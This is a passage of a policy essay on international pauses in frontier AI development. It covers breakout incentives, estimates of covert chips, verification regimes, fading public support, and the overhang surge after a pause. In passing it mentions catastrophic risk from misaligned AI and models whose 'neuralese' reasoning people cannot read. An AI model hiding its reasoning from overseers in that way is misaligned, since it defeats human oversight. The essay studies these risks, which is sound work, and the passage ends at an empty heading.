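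Cooperation can also fail because a race is too dangerous or not dangerous enough. In addition to the payoffs in the table, Gan simulates a scenario in which a race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. The leader would rather let a cheater get ahead than join such a race, so its threat to restart isn't credible and no amount of monitoring can deter a breakout. Safety research during the pause slowly makes a race less dangerous, and the threat becomes credible after 6.1 months, but cooperation can then be sustained only until month 10.4. If a race carries only a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but avoiding the race is worth so little that the agreement lasts about three days at the baseline cost. (Gan calls the monthly risk of catastrophe the "hazard", which is unrelated to the breakdown rate.)

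The argument more basically assumes that being overtaken at the frozen frontier is harmful. In Gan's own simulation, a follower that breaks out on the first day while the leader waits the full three years does pass the frozen frontier, but the leader still reaches AI better than human scientists first, at month 39.6. The follower loses its lead because, once ahead, it has nobody to borrow from and its own research runs at about 13% of the leader's speed. This breakout does little harm if all that matters is who reaches that level first, but the shrinking window matters if a temporary lead is dangerous in itself, for example because it gives an attacker a few months of superior cyberweapons.

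The direction of the effect is much more robust than the dates, because it requires only that a cheat's research capacity grows while everyone else stands still. Gan tried different rivals and stakes, and a version in which the whole transition takes twice as long. The window shrank in every case that started with one. How fast it shrinks depends on how much computing power a cheat can use, which need not grow with the world's data centres if the pause is well inspected.

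### Better algorithms have the same effect as more chips

Because algorithms keep improving, Scher and colleagues expect that by the time their treaty could take effect, models trained at its upper limit of 10²⁴ FLOP will be more capable, potentially much more, than models trained at that limit today. If, for example, the compute needed for a given capability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁷ FLOP to train now would fit under the limit after ten years.

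In Gan's equations, the time a secret project needs depends heavily on whether it can add chips or improve its algorithms. In the main example, the follower's own research equals what 1.7% of the leader's compute would produce, which is a reasonable stand-in for a secret programme. Suppose such a programme starts from the frozen frontier, where AI can already automate machine learning engineering, and works alone towards AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If its chips multiply as fast as Gan assumes for the whole industry, it gets there in about four years. With a fixed stock of chips and no better algorithms, it would take about 20 years. If better algorithms doubled the effective power of that fixed stock every year, it would take about six years.

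The response window also shrinks as algorithms improve. With fixed chips and algorithms, the follower would need about 15 months to reach the frozen frontier whenever it started. If better algorithms doubled the value of its chips every year, the window would start at 13.3 months and take about three and a half years to fall to the 6.9 months at which Gan's bargain fails. Tracking new chips therefore slows the erosion a great deal, but can't stop it unless algorithms also stop improving.

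The research restrictions in Scher and colleagues' treaty also cover work that would undermine verification, and compliance checks would rely partly on interviews and whistleblowers. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogues 28 of the most promising ways to verify such limits. Some target covert projects, and others monitor openly declared organisations or the use of declared chips. The ranking is based on an informal assessment of costs and benefits, because nobody has yet run such a regime.

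The AI Futures Project's Plan A raises capability mainly by adding compute in monitored data centres and holds back algorithmic progress, because ideas leak to covert projects and chips don't. A secret programme then has little new to copy, and it falls further behind as the legal data centres grow.

*Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post by a blogger who contributed to the scenario, argues that once a dangerous AI can be trained on an ordinary university's hardware, no agreement between distrustful parties can work, because anyone could be hiding a few scattered supercomputers. Completely stopping the trend toward that point might require authoritarian measures or a general economic slowdown. The post concludes that the parties should get what they want from the deal within a decade or two.

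### How large a covert project could be

Published estimates put the hidden share of the world's AI chips at a few percent or less. The lowest are in *Covert AI Projects*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's scenario. Assuming the United States carries out Plan A's policies well, the group expects with 80% confidence that a competent Chinese effort begun a year before the deal would obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The middle estimate is about 1.5 million H100-equivalents (the computing power of that many Nvidia H100 chips), before allowing for the chance that someone discovers the project later. In the scenario itself, the secret project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, compared with roughly 200 million worldwide at the start of 2029.

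*Introducing Plan A* gives a similar account. In it, the two governments trace 98.5% of existing chips, and a rival that hid all of the remaining 1.5% would need more than a decade to turn them into a decisive advantage. That agrees fairly well with the 20 years Gan's equations give for a fixed stock of about the same size. Gan speaks of months and the AI Futures Project of years because Gan's follower only has to reach a frontier six months ahead of it, with plenty to copy on the way, while the AI Futures Project asks when a hidden project could set off an intelligence explosion.

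*How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a study of ways to verify and enforce international AI agreements, leaves more room for doubt. Public information links 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips produced to the companies that own them, and investigators could probably trace much of the remainder. That leaves on the order of a million chips, about 5% of the total, as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The study judges that a facility of 100,000 H100-equivalents would be difficult to hide, but does not rule one out with full confidence. It does not estimate the odds of detection, because these depend on what intelligence agencies can do by combining their methods, and little of that is public.

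A million missing chips need not all be in one secret programme, since many of them may be broken, in storage or spread over thousands of small buyers. The bound matters mostly because it is so far below the world total. Similarly, Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99% of AI compute sits in large data centres that governments could declare.

Time can also work against a cheat. A secret programme that needs ten years has to survive ten years of inspections, defectors and espionage. If the chance of discovery were 20% a year (an invented figure), the programme would have about an 11% chance of staying hidden for all ten years. The AI Futures Project thinks a project as large as the one in its scenario would very likely be discovered, and expects better verification technology to remove the remaining doubt by 2040. MIRI responds similarly to the objection that countries would cheat. Its proposed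 treaty combines monitoring of the chip supply chain and data centres with checks on what the chips are doing, so a secret project would have to evade several kinds of scrutiny at once.

A long pause gives inspectors more chances to catch a cheat, but it also lets the cheat get more capability from each hidden chip. Which effect is larger depends mainly on whether the cheat can add hidden chips and keep getting useful algorithms. If inspectors control both the chips and the algorithms, a breakout begun in the fifth year is not much more dangerous than one begun in the first. If they control neither, Gan's account of a shrinking window is roughly right.

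### Capping chips, or removing them

The most direct remedy is to stop the growth in compute that a cheat could use. Scher and colleagues propose that governments locate existing chips, move them to monitored facilities and track every new one from the factory. Inspectors would need continuous physical access to the chips until engineers develop tamper-resistant mechanisms inside them. The treaty's limit of 16 H100-equivalents outside monitored sites supports its limit on training, because 16 H100s running without interruption for a year can perform at most about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the amount the treaty bans in a single training run.

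Scher and colleagues propose a treaty that would let the parties change the thresholds after it takes effect, which they would have to do as algorithms improve. This gets harder the longer governments wait to agree, because chips spread and more countries learn to make them.

A stricter version would remove advanced chips and dismantle the factories that make them. A cheat would then have to rebuild an industry before training anything, which would take years and be hard to hide. But the value of a hidden chip depends on how many legal ones there are. A hundred thousand secret chips would give their owner very little in the AI Futures Project's scenario, where they are about 0.05% of the 200 million chips, but they would be the most powerful cluster on Earth if the world had destroyed its other AI chips. Removal makes a new project slower to start but any hidden stock far more valuable, so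 it needs better searches at the beginning than a cap does.

### Limits that preserve a minimum breakout time

Negotiators could also write the response window into the agreement by setting a minimum breakout time, such as one year, instead of a fixed number of chips or size of training run. They would then set the other limits so that no party could reach a dangerous capability faster than that. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran applied the same idea to producing the material for a bomb.

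The minimum breakout time depends on the strongest AI that parties may keep and the compute they may use, both of which governments can change. An agreement could therefore permit a stronger model with fewer chips or a weaker model with more of them. When someone published a more efficient training method, the parties would have to cut the compute that each may hold, or withdraw the most capable models and delete their weights. In Gan's terms, keeping the window at 12 months would require research capacity to stay constant, so every gain in algorithms would need a matching cut in chips.

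Such a limit is harder to calculate for AI than for uranium, because an AI that is halfway to a dangerous capability can help with the remaining research, while having half the enriched uranium for a bomb doesn't speed up enriching the rest. The breakout time therefore falls faster as the permitted level rises, and it is already short at the start of a pause that begins late, when AI does much of the research. Deleting the newest models would set everyone back only to the level of the best models whose weights are already public, since nobody can recall those.

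The estimates of breakout time are also uncertain. If they could be wrong by a factor of three, parties that want to be confident of having one year must aim for three. That could mean giving up models that millions of people already use, which is a much harder request than not building the next one. A government could also dispute any estimate it found inconvenient. Inspectors can weigh uranium, but breakout time for AI has to be calculated with a model like Gan's, and each side would want to choose the assumptions.

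## Why political support for a pause may fade or harden

A pause can end even if nobody cheats, because a government that adopted it can drop it. If this risk shrinks as the pause ages, more of the delay comes in the later years, so negotiators lose more by settling for a shorter pause than they would if the risk grew.

### How attention fades

Public concern about a problem often fades long before anyone has solved it. Anthony Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, called this the issue-attention cycle. At first, experts are worried but the public pays no attention. Then dramatic events alarm people, but they feel confident that somebody can fix the problem quickly. They next learn how much a solution would cost, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of them. Some get discouraged, some avoid the subject and others get bored, until a newer problem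 draws their attention. After that, the original problem attracts only occasional bursts of interest.

Governments are most likely to adopt a pause when public alarm is high. Its first years would then fall in the part of the public attention cycle when people are losing interest and discovering what a pause requires them to give up.

According to Downs, a problem tends to go through the issue-attention cycle if it hurts only a minority, if a majority or a powerful minority profits from its causes, and if it is no longer exciting. AI risk already meets the first two conditions, since few people have suffered from an AI that escaped control, while companies and their customers gain from AI every day. A successful pause would meet the third. Downs's example is the American city riots of the 1960s, which held the public's attention while television showed them every night and lost it when the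 riots, or the coverage, stopped. During a pause, no startling new models would appear, developers would repair the worst faults of the old ones, and frightening incidents would probably become rarer. Voters would see a restriction and no danger, as they would if the danger had never existed, so they could not tell from the calm whether the pause was working.

Research on the COVID-19 pandemic suggests that support follows visible danger. *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence* describes a Dutch study that surveyed 20,475 people in six rounds between December 2020 and March 2022. Support for most precautions rose and fell roughly with the severity of the pandemic and the strictness of official policy. People's behavior changed much less. Companies might likewise keep obeying a pause after voters stop caring about it, but politicians who want to repeal a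 law pay attention to what voters think.

Losing attention is a milder problem than losing support, though. Resources for the Future, a research institute, reviewed about a decade of polls on the environment, the issue that had prompted Downs to write. Few people still named pollution as one of the country's biggest problems, but support for environmental protection had held up. Downs expected the agencies and programmes that a government creates while the public is alarmed to persist, and often to have some effect, after public attention fades.

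*In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) tested this idea on 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Activity in almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, usually during or just after the peak of public concern. In five areas, including defence, welfare and transport, activity after the peak was on average 66% higher than before it. This is only indirect evidence of durable policy, because closing an agency also counts as activity. However, after a peak, the government replaced organisations much more often than it simply closed them.

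### Costs with names attached

A pause also has identifiable victims. A patient may die of a disease that a later model might have helped to cure, and a company may cancel a data centre and lay off the people building it. If the pause prevents a disaster, nobody can identify the people it saved. The economist Thomas Schelling observed in 1968 that people will send money to save one named child but resist a tax that would prevent many deaths among strangers.

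The harms of a pause can be more visible than its benefits, even when the benefits are much larger. About 9.7 million people died of cancer in 2022. Suppose, for illustration, that a one-year pause delayed treatments that would have prevented a tenth of those deaths. Nearly a million people would die, and their families would know to blame the pause. Suppose the same pause also lowered the risk of human extinction by one percentage point. That would save about 82 million lives in expectation, but nobody could identify the people saved. The real medical harm would be smaller than that of delaying every treatment by a full year, because researchers could keep using existing AI.

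Jobs are a less straightforward case, since many people want a slowdown to keep theirs. In Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 79% of respondents expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs over the next ten years. Ortutay and Sanders (2026), in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, quote a Minnesota truck driver who can picture driverless trucks running on his interstate day and night. But a job that a pause protects is almost as hard to see as a disaster it averts. If that driver were still working three years into a pause, he would have no way of knowing whether the pause was the reason.

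People facing a large, definite loss also tend to organise better than people who each gain a little safety. The AI industry's first big attempt to organise went badly. Leading the Future, a political fund that opposes AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. In October, Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* that it had received no new donations in the previous quarter and had spent only $28.4 million. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million donation after protests from OpenAI staff. Meanwhile, funds that favour AI safety were raising and spending millions. Hashim and Irwin plainly dislike Leading the Future, but their figures come largely from official filings. A better reason not to read too much into the fund's troubles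 is that nobody had yet imposed a pause, and companies facing a halt to their main line of research would have much more to fight for.

### What wore out during the pandemic and what did not

In 2020, governments asked billions of people to accept visible burdens for a partly invisible benefit. *A worldwide assessment of changes in adherence to COVID-19 protective behaviours* (Petherick, Goldszmidt and colleagues, 2021) measured how people's compliance changed, using 238,797 survey responses from 14 countries. It compared each later month with the first 30 days after a country's first compulsory measure, and adjusted for changes in the rules so that the results would reflect how willingly people followed them. The table shows the changes in points on a five-point scale.

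| Behaviour | After 150–180 days | After 210–240 days |
|---|---|---|
| Avoiding gatherings | −0.68 | −0.54 |
| Avoiding going out | −0.54 | −0.46 |
| Wearing a mask | +0.73 | +0.99 |

During the COVID-19 pandemic, distancing declined for about half a year and then partly recovered. Mobile-phone data from 124 countries show the same pattern. Mask wearing kept rising, faster than the rules alone would explain. Petherick and colleagues attribute the difference to masks being a small burden that becomes a habit, while the burden of staying away from other people builds up. Adherence to distancing also fell less in countries where people trust one another more. The study is observational, so it can't prove that any of these factors caused the pattern.

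For most people, a pause on frontier AI would be like wearing a mask. They would keep the AI they already use and have to do nothing. For the laboratories and their investors, it would be like distancing, because their losses would grow every month. A pause is therefore more likely to lose support among a few powerful organisations than among the public, unless it starts to burden the public too.

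People seem less willing to accept a restriction the longer it is meant to last. *Understanding public support for COVID-19 pandemic mitigation measures over time* cites a German experiment in which acceptance of a lockdown fell mainly with its duration and depended little on how extensive or flexible the restrictions were. A Spanish survey found the same effect of duration. This matters for the choice between Pauses A and B because the ten-year pause could produce less delay only if the longer commitment weakened it from the start, and the German result suggests that it might. The result also suggests that voters might prefer a strict, short pause to a mild, long slowdown. But a lockdown would have restricted each respondent's own life, while few voters would notice a halt in training runs from day to day.

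*Development and validation of the pandemic fatigue scale* includes an experiment with 1,584 people in which researchers manipulated the loss of motivation that comes with fatigue and found that it reduced people's intention to follow precautions. But in the United States, support for distancing fell between April and June 2020 and then stayed stable until November. If support for a pause followed the same course, it would be most at risk early on.

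### When the government changes

A pause can also lose its political backing in a single day. In October 2023, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers of the largest AI models to tell the government about their training runs and share the results of safety tests. President Donald Trump, whose party had promised to repeal the order, rescinded it less than 15 months later, on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The order was the previous president's policy, and Trump could end it with his signature alone. Heavy burdens on developers don't explain the repeal, since the order had not stopped anyone from training a model.

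The testing institute that the Commerce Department had set up after the order survived. The new administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and changed its emphasis. Peters and Hogwood call this succession, in which a government replaces an organisation with another that deals with a similar problem. In their data, a burst of activity was usually followed by succession. So the 2023 order left behind an office with staff and expertise but no rule.

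The risk that a pause will break down jumps at elections, whose dates are known in advance. The White House changed party after five of the seven presidential elections from 2000 to 2024. Suppose that a pause depended only on the president and that half of all new presidents from the other party would end it, an invented figure. Each election would then carry a 36% chance of ending the pause. A ten-year pause would span two or three elections and have about a one in three chance of surviving them. A one-year pause that began at a random point in a presidential term would have a 91% chance of surviving, because three times out of four it would finish before the next inauguration. Short pauses therefore have an advantage when they depend on one leader's support, since they can finish before a new president takes office.

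### What Americans say about slowing AI

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. In Pew Research Center's February survey, *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63% of adults held that view and 2% thought AI was advancing too slowly. Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026) gives 71% for an Economist/YouGov poll published in May, and AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026) gives 64% for late September. These figures don't form a trend, because the pollsters offered different answer choices. Pew recorded 16% as unsure, and excluding them would raise its figure to 75%.

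Polls that repeat the same question are more useful for judging whether concern lasts. Gallup found that 40% of Americans thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Concern had faded within two years of the open letter that asked for a six-month pause, even though there had been no pause whose costs could explain the drop, but it returned within a year. Quinnipiac (2026), a university poll, found that the share who think the government does too little to regulate AI rose from 69% in April 2025 to 74% in March 2026. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) found that the share who were angry about AI rose from 19% in late 2024 to 30% in August 2026.

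Fewer pollsters ask about a pause. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), just under two-thirds of American adults supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe. The institute published the 2023 open letter, so it has an interest in the result. Surveys in 2023 found between 51% and 61% in favour of some kind of pause, depending on the wording, so support has at least not collapsed. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reported in September that Americans want to slow AI development rather than stop it, which suits a waiting period better than a long halt.

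Poll questions about speed alone don't measure what people would give up to slow AI development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll that did mention a tradeoff. Eight in ten voters preferred careful development, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. That is encouraging for supporters of a pause, but losing a lead is abstract until a Chinese company releases a better model, and support could fade if that happens.

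The Democrats' victory in the November 2026 midterm elections has only modestly improved the prospects for a pause. In an AP-NORC poll, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans said AI was developing too quickly. However, Ortutay and Sanders report that Trump opposes slowing AI for fear that China would gain an advantage. He could veto any pause law until January 2029, and an override takes two-thirds of both chambers. A pause law before then would therefore need either his consent or many Republican votes, which could make it more durable if it passed. In the same poll, 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well and the rest split almost evenly, so neither party yet has a clear advantage on the issue. A pause that Democrats passed alone would be more likely to be reversed, as Biden's order was.

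AI shares also fell sharply that autumn. According to the financial news site 24/7 Wall St., the PHLX index of chip stocks lost a quarter of its value over October and November. Reuters reported that investors were worried about returns on AI spending, and that the Democrats' victory might slow the building of data centres. The fall could make a pause easier to adopt, because a government gives up less by halting a weak industry than a booming one. In a February poll by YouGov (2026), 54% of Americans already thought companies were investing too much in AI, and only 4% too little. People whose savings have since shrunk may feel differently, though, and opponents could blame a new pause for losses that began before it. In a recession, a government looking for growth could also lift the pause as a stimulus that costs it nothing. The fall therefore probably helps a campaign for a pause more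 than it would help a pause already in force.

### German reactors

Some restrictions get stronger over time. In 2000, Germany's government of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the electricity companies to limit the remaining life of every nuclear reactor, and a 2002 law put the agreement into effect. Angela Merkel's centre-right coalition extended the reactors' lives in late 2010, by 12 years on average. But after the accident at Japan's Fukushima plant in March 2011, Merkel shut the oldest reactors, and that summer parliament voted by a large majority to close the rest by the end of 2022. The gas shortage that followed Russia's invasion of Ukraine delayed the closure of the last three reactors until 15 April 2023.

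By then, most Germans polled said closing the reactors was a mistake. The restriction survived partly because it had a permanent constituency in the Greens, who had grown out of the anti-nuclear movement and were back in government. The companies had also adapted, which made a reversal more expensive each year. After 2011 they planned for closure, and by 2022 a long extension would have meant ordering new fuel, catching up on safety reviews and keeping staff who had expected to leave.

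Unlike the German case, most proposed AI pauses would preserve the capacity to restart. Data centres would keep expanding to serve customers and researchers would stay employed, so a government that changed its mind could quickly resume frontier training at a larger scale than before. To copy the German effect, an agreement would have to reduce that capacity, for example by removing chips, but this would also make the pause hard to end once it was no longer needed.

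### European limits on modified crops

European governments restricted genetically modified (GM) crops in the late 1990s, after the mad cow disease crisis had damaged trust in food regulators. The European Union approved no new GM products between 1998 and 2004. The United States, Canada and Argentina challenged the halt at the World Trade Organization and won in 2006. By then the EU had formally ended the halt and replaced it with strict rules on approval, labelling and tracing. In 2015 a new law allowed each member state to ban GM cultivation on its own territory, and more than half of them did. European farmers have since grown almost no GM crops except one type of maize, mostly in Spain.

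The rules gave some businesses an interest in keeping them. Labels gave supermarkets a reason to remove GM ingredients, and their suppliers, along with organic farmers, then had a market to protect. Shoppers noticed nothing missing, because the first GM crops had mainly helped farmers control weeds and insects, and European livestock farmers could still import GM soya as feed. The ban might have been much harder to defend if the crops had offered shoppers something they wanted, such as visibly cheaper or healthier food. In the United States, the same crops never became a lasting controversy.

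The restriction hardened even though scientific bodies judged the approved crops to be as safe as conventional ones. A restriction's durability therefore doesn't show that it is wise, and habit could also keep a mistaken AI pause in place. The two cases are also weak evidence of how often restrictions harden, since they are well known because they lasted.

### What would make the breakdown rate fall

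A pause set by law is harder to undo than one set by executive order. A president can end an executive order with one signature, but repealing a US law normally takes a majority in the House, 60 of the 100 senators and the president's agreement. The same hurdles make a law harder to pass. Under Amodei's outline, however, any extension of the wait would depend on an agency, and presidents usually choose the people who run agencies. A new administration could leave the law untouched and never extend a wait. The extensions, which could supply a year of delay, would therefore be almost as vulnerable to a change of president as Biden's order.

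A pause would also be more likely to last if the people who could end it had something to lose. Letting companies keep selling access to existing models would protect their income, and moving chips from research to customers, as Larsen and Dean suggest for their compute cap, might raise it. Leading laboratories might come to like a rule that stopped newcomers from overtaking them. Inspectors, auditors and makers of monitoring equipment would have jobs and contracts that depended on the pause, much as European suppliers came to depend on the market for GM-free food. Because these interests take years to form, the pause would be most likely to break down in its first year or two. If it survived that period, the risk would fall over time.

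Governments could also remind the public of the danger by publishing the results of safety tests on existing models and reports of incidents and of any secret projects that inspectors discovered. This would slow the loss of public interest that Downs described, at little cost, although the public might stop listening to warnings that never came true. A second accident would strengthen support more than any report, as Fukushima did in Germany, but nobody can plan on one, and it could come too late.

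Germany could give up nuclear power and the European Union could restrict genetically modified crops without other countries doing the same, because French reactors and American modified crops did not threaten them. A pause on AI would lack that advantage. If a country outside the pause came close to the frontier, or if inspectors lost confidence that they could catch a breakout in time, voters and ministers would have a new reason each year to leave, however well established the pause was in law and habit. The chance of the pause breaking down in a given year would keep falling only if verification improved at least as fast as cheating got easier and the pause included every country that could catch up.

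## What happens when a long pause collapses

A pause delays AI by its full length only if progress later resumes at the old speed, and it could well resume faster. While frontier training is paused, factories keep making chips and researchers keep having ideas. This creates an overhang, a growing gap between the AI that exists and the AI that developers could build with the chips and ideas available. When the pause ends, developers use up the overhang in a catch-up surge of fast progress that cancels part of the delay. If the pause collapses, the surge comes at a time nobody planned for.

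### How the overhang builds up

Chips usually make up most of the overhang, because companies can switch the data centres they built for customers to research when the pause ends. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, the world has 16 times as much after two years.

Better algorithms add to the overhang, because researchers can improve training methods on models too small for the rules to cover. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* (Barnett, 2023) cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given performance in computer vision halved about every nine months. At that rate, the same performance would need about a sixth of the compute after two years. Progress would probably be slower during a pause, since nobody could test the new methods at full scale.

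Laboratories would also accumulate ideas that the rules forbid them to use. Under the AI Futures Project's Plan A, companies would publish their new algorithms, and an international consortium would decide which were too dangerous to run. In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026), Tom Davidson points out that a country that broke the deal could start using all the banned methods almost immediately.

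### A year of progress in four months

Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, gives a growth law that shows how much of a pause the surge cancels:

speed of progress = research ability of the best model × √(compute used for research)

A model of a given capability is equally good at research no matter when laboratories build it, so under this law a pause changes only the amount of compute. With compute doubling every six months, research capacity (the square root in the formula) doubles every year.

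Let capacity be 1 when the pause begins. Without a pause, it would grow from 1 to 2 over the next year and average about 1.44. After a 24-month pause it starts at 4 and keeps growing, so laboratories do the same amount of research in 3.9 months. More generally, if a milestone was m years away when a pause of d years began, reaching it after the pause takes

log₂(1 + (2^m − 1) / 2^d) years

With m = 1 and d = 2, this is log₂(1.25), or 0.32 years. The milestone arrives 27.9 months after the pause began instead of 12, a delay of 15.9 months. The surge cancels about 8 of the pause's 24 months. For this milestone it can never cancel more than 12, the time the work would have taken without a pause.

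| Length of pause | Time to make the next year's progress | Delay to that milestone | Delay lost to the surge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 7.0 months | 7.0 months | 5.0 months |
| 2 years | 3.9 months | 15.9 months | 8.1 months |
| 3 years | 2.0 months | 26.0 months | 10.0 months |
| 5 years | 16 days | 48.5 months | 11.5 months |
| 10 years | 12 hours | 108.0 months | 12.0 months |

The last two rows aren't credible as forecasts. Compute would have to grow about a million-fold in ten years, and some research takes a fixed amount of time however many chips there are. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* gives the example of an experiment that takes a week. Such bottlenecks would slow the surge and preserve more of the delay.

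The surge cancels a larger share of a short pause than of a long one. Suppose that Pause A (one year, with a breakdown rate of 0.05 a year) and Pause B (ten years, with a rate of 0.3) both begin a year before the milestone, and that laboratories use the whole overhang whenever either pause ends. A's expected delay falls from about 1.0 years to 0.6, and B's from 3.2 to 2.5. B's expected delay therefore rises from 3.25 times A's to about 4.4 times. The overhang can be an argument for short pauses only if the surge itself is dangerous, because the long pause still delays the milestone more.

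Under the same law, early pauses cause little delay. If a milestone is five years away, a two-year pause delays it by only about seven weeks, because laboratories do most of the research in the last year or two, when they have the most compute. By this calculation, the six-month pause that the 2023 open letter requested would have delayed a milestone five years away by about a week. Both estimates assume that companies buy as many chips during a pause as they otherwise would, though they would probably buy fewer.

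### Why the speed of the climb may matter more than its date

In Gan's scenario, AI takes 18 months at full speed to go from fully automating software engineering to beating top human experts at virtually every cognitive task. If development first pauses for 24 months, the transition then takes 6.5 months. It ends about a year later than it would have, but people have roughly a third of the time to deal with each stage. *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?*, a 2023 post by the research group AI Impacts, describes how such a surge gives safety researchers less time to work with each new model and society less time to get used to one level of AI before the next appears.

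In Gan's model, a surge can be dangerous only if taking training steps faster makes them riskier. The model includes a risk for every month a dangerous AI is in use and a risk for every step of training a stronger one. Gan assumes that a step carries the same risk at any speed, so a surge makes the world safer by reducing the months people spend with dangerous systems before the transition ends. In the calculation, a 12-month pause at the start of the transition lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything useful in that time. A pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the risk, because the AI in use during the pause is already more dangerous.

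Extending the calculation to a 24-month pause brings the chance of catastrophe down to about 65%. But if a step becomes twice as dangerous when laboratories take it twice as fast, the figure rises to about 85%. The pause leaves the risk unchanged if doubling the speed makes each step about 40% more dangerous. Nobody has measured how much speed adds to the danger, but an increase of at least 40% seems plausible. A laboratory that trains a new generation every few weeks has little time to find out what is wrong with the last one, and it may have to rely on checks designed for much weaker models.

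### The objections of 2023 and the replies to them

Nora Belrose made the overhang a main argument against a pause in the 2023 debate. The computing power a dollar buys had doubled every 2.5 years between 2006 and 2021, so she expected AI systems to run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after 20 years. Lifting the pause all at once would then cause a sudden jump in capability, and she thought nearly all the catastrophic risk from misaligned AI came from sudden jumps. She accepted that governments could lift a pause gradually, but doubted they would manage it well. She argued that even then, the compute laboratories could legally use would grow faster than it would have without a pause.

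Barnett worried instead that governments might be afraid to end a long pause, because the overhang grows as the pause continues and everyone can see it growing. They might extend the pause repeatedly or lift it only very slowly. This outcome is more realistic than the one Belrose feared if a single authority controls the end of the pause, but less realistic if one defector can end it for everyone.

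The size of the overhang depends on how many chips companies build. Belrose's 16-fold gain over ten years comes only from cheaper computing. In Gan's account, laboratories gain as much in two years, mainly because they also buy far more chips. If a treaty capped the world's stock of chips, as Scher and colleagues propose, the remaining overhang would come mainly from better algorithms.

Davidson therefore suggests starting with the opposite of Plan A. Governments would ban new data centres and chip factories and let capabilities rise slowly through better software. The serious drawbacks are that secret projects could copy the new software, and that developers would lose the abundant compute that lets them choose safer but less efficient designs, such as models that reason in readable text rather than "neuralese" (internal signals people can't read). Davidson isn't sure which approach is safer,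 but prefers to begin with software because governments could add chips later and would find it very hard to destroy them. Larsen (2026), in *Plan A*, a post about further research on the scenario, accepts that a version limiting compute would be easier to enforce.

Supporters of a pause can also reply that safety knowledge accumulates along with the chips. In Gan's simulation of two rival countries, the chance of catastrophe is 80% if both race at full speed, 27% if both first pause for 12 months while continuing safety research, and 7% if they pause for 24 months. These figures include the faster climb after the pause, but they still assume that speed doesn't make a step more dangerous and that the first country to finish ends the danger. If the second country's AI stays dangerous until that country also finishes, the chance of catastrophe after a 24-month pause is 79%. So the accumulated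 knowledge helps a lot if it carries over to much stronger models and the first country to finish can protect everyone, and much less otherwise.

### A planned restart and a sudden collapse

The third reply to the 2023 objections is that governments can restart AI development in stages. In Gan's growth law, a laboratory that starts a year late can follow its original path with an eighth of its compute instead of half, because by then it has four times as many chips. After a two-year pause it needs only about 3%. If a rule limited every laboratory to that share, there would be no surge, and the spare chips could serve customers or do safety research. Gan estimates that the chance of catastrophe would be 8%, compared with 75% at full speed, if laboratories spent a year only on safety research and then restarted this way, with all their spare compute still used for safety. That holds even if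 safety research is only 69% as productive as the scenario assumes.

A staged restart requires the agreement to last longer than the pause. The limit on research has to hold throughout the restart, when every laboratory could go much faster by ignoring it and AI is getting more valuable each month. Someone also has to set the pace. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of Plan A, argues that the scenario explains in detail how governments would monitor compute and threaten each other's data centres, but has no real procedure for making decisions. Without one, the parties could agree that the pause should end and still disagree about how fast to go.

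After a collapse there is no limit on research and probably no time to negotiate one. If one country withdraws openly, its rivals are likely to resume too, and all of them will have an overhang of chips and algorithms accumulated during the pause. If a country restarts in secret, it uses its overhang while the others wait, and they have less time to respond than they would have had at the start of the pause. A government may also break the agreement hastily because it believes a rival is about to. The bigger the overhang, the stronger its reason to go first, since a few weeks' head start can be decisive in a fast race.

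A pause can also decay without a clear break. Regulators might become too friendly with the companies they oversee, or approve models whose risks they underestimate. Laboratories would then use up the overhang gradually, which is better than a sudden race, but other parties to the pause would have no obvious moment to object.

### Few surges in other technologies

AI Impacts looked for overhangs in technologies that depend heavily on one input, as vehicles depend on engines and large structures on steel. If such a technology stops advancing while its input keeps improving, an overhang should show up as unusually fast growth once progress resumes. It concluded there are no clear examples.

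The closest case is the land speed record. John Cobb's record of 394 miles per hour, set in 1947, stood until the 1960s. By then aircraft makers had developed much better jet engines, and jet-powered cars passed 600 miles per hour in 1965. The record then rose by only about 33 miles per hour over the next 18 years. AI Impacts calls this a partial overhang that didn't last, in a technology that few people worked on. The US navy may have followed a similar pattern between the world wars, but the other great powers' navies did not, and the size of a navy depends mainly on the international situation.

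This is a reason to doubt that surges are common, but it is weak evidence about AI. Rules have rarely halted a technology while its main input grew several-fold a year, so history has few comparable cases. Engineers who build ships or bridges also have to learn by making large things that are slow to build, whereas a laboratory with 16 times as many chips can run more experiments straight away. AI may also do much of the research itself by the time a pause ends. Activity has jumped when some political agreements ended, as with the Soviet nuclear tests of 1961.

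### How Plan A prepares for a breakdown

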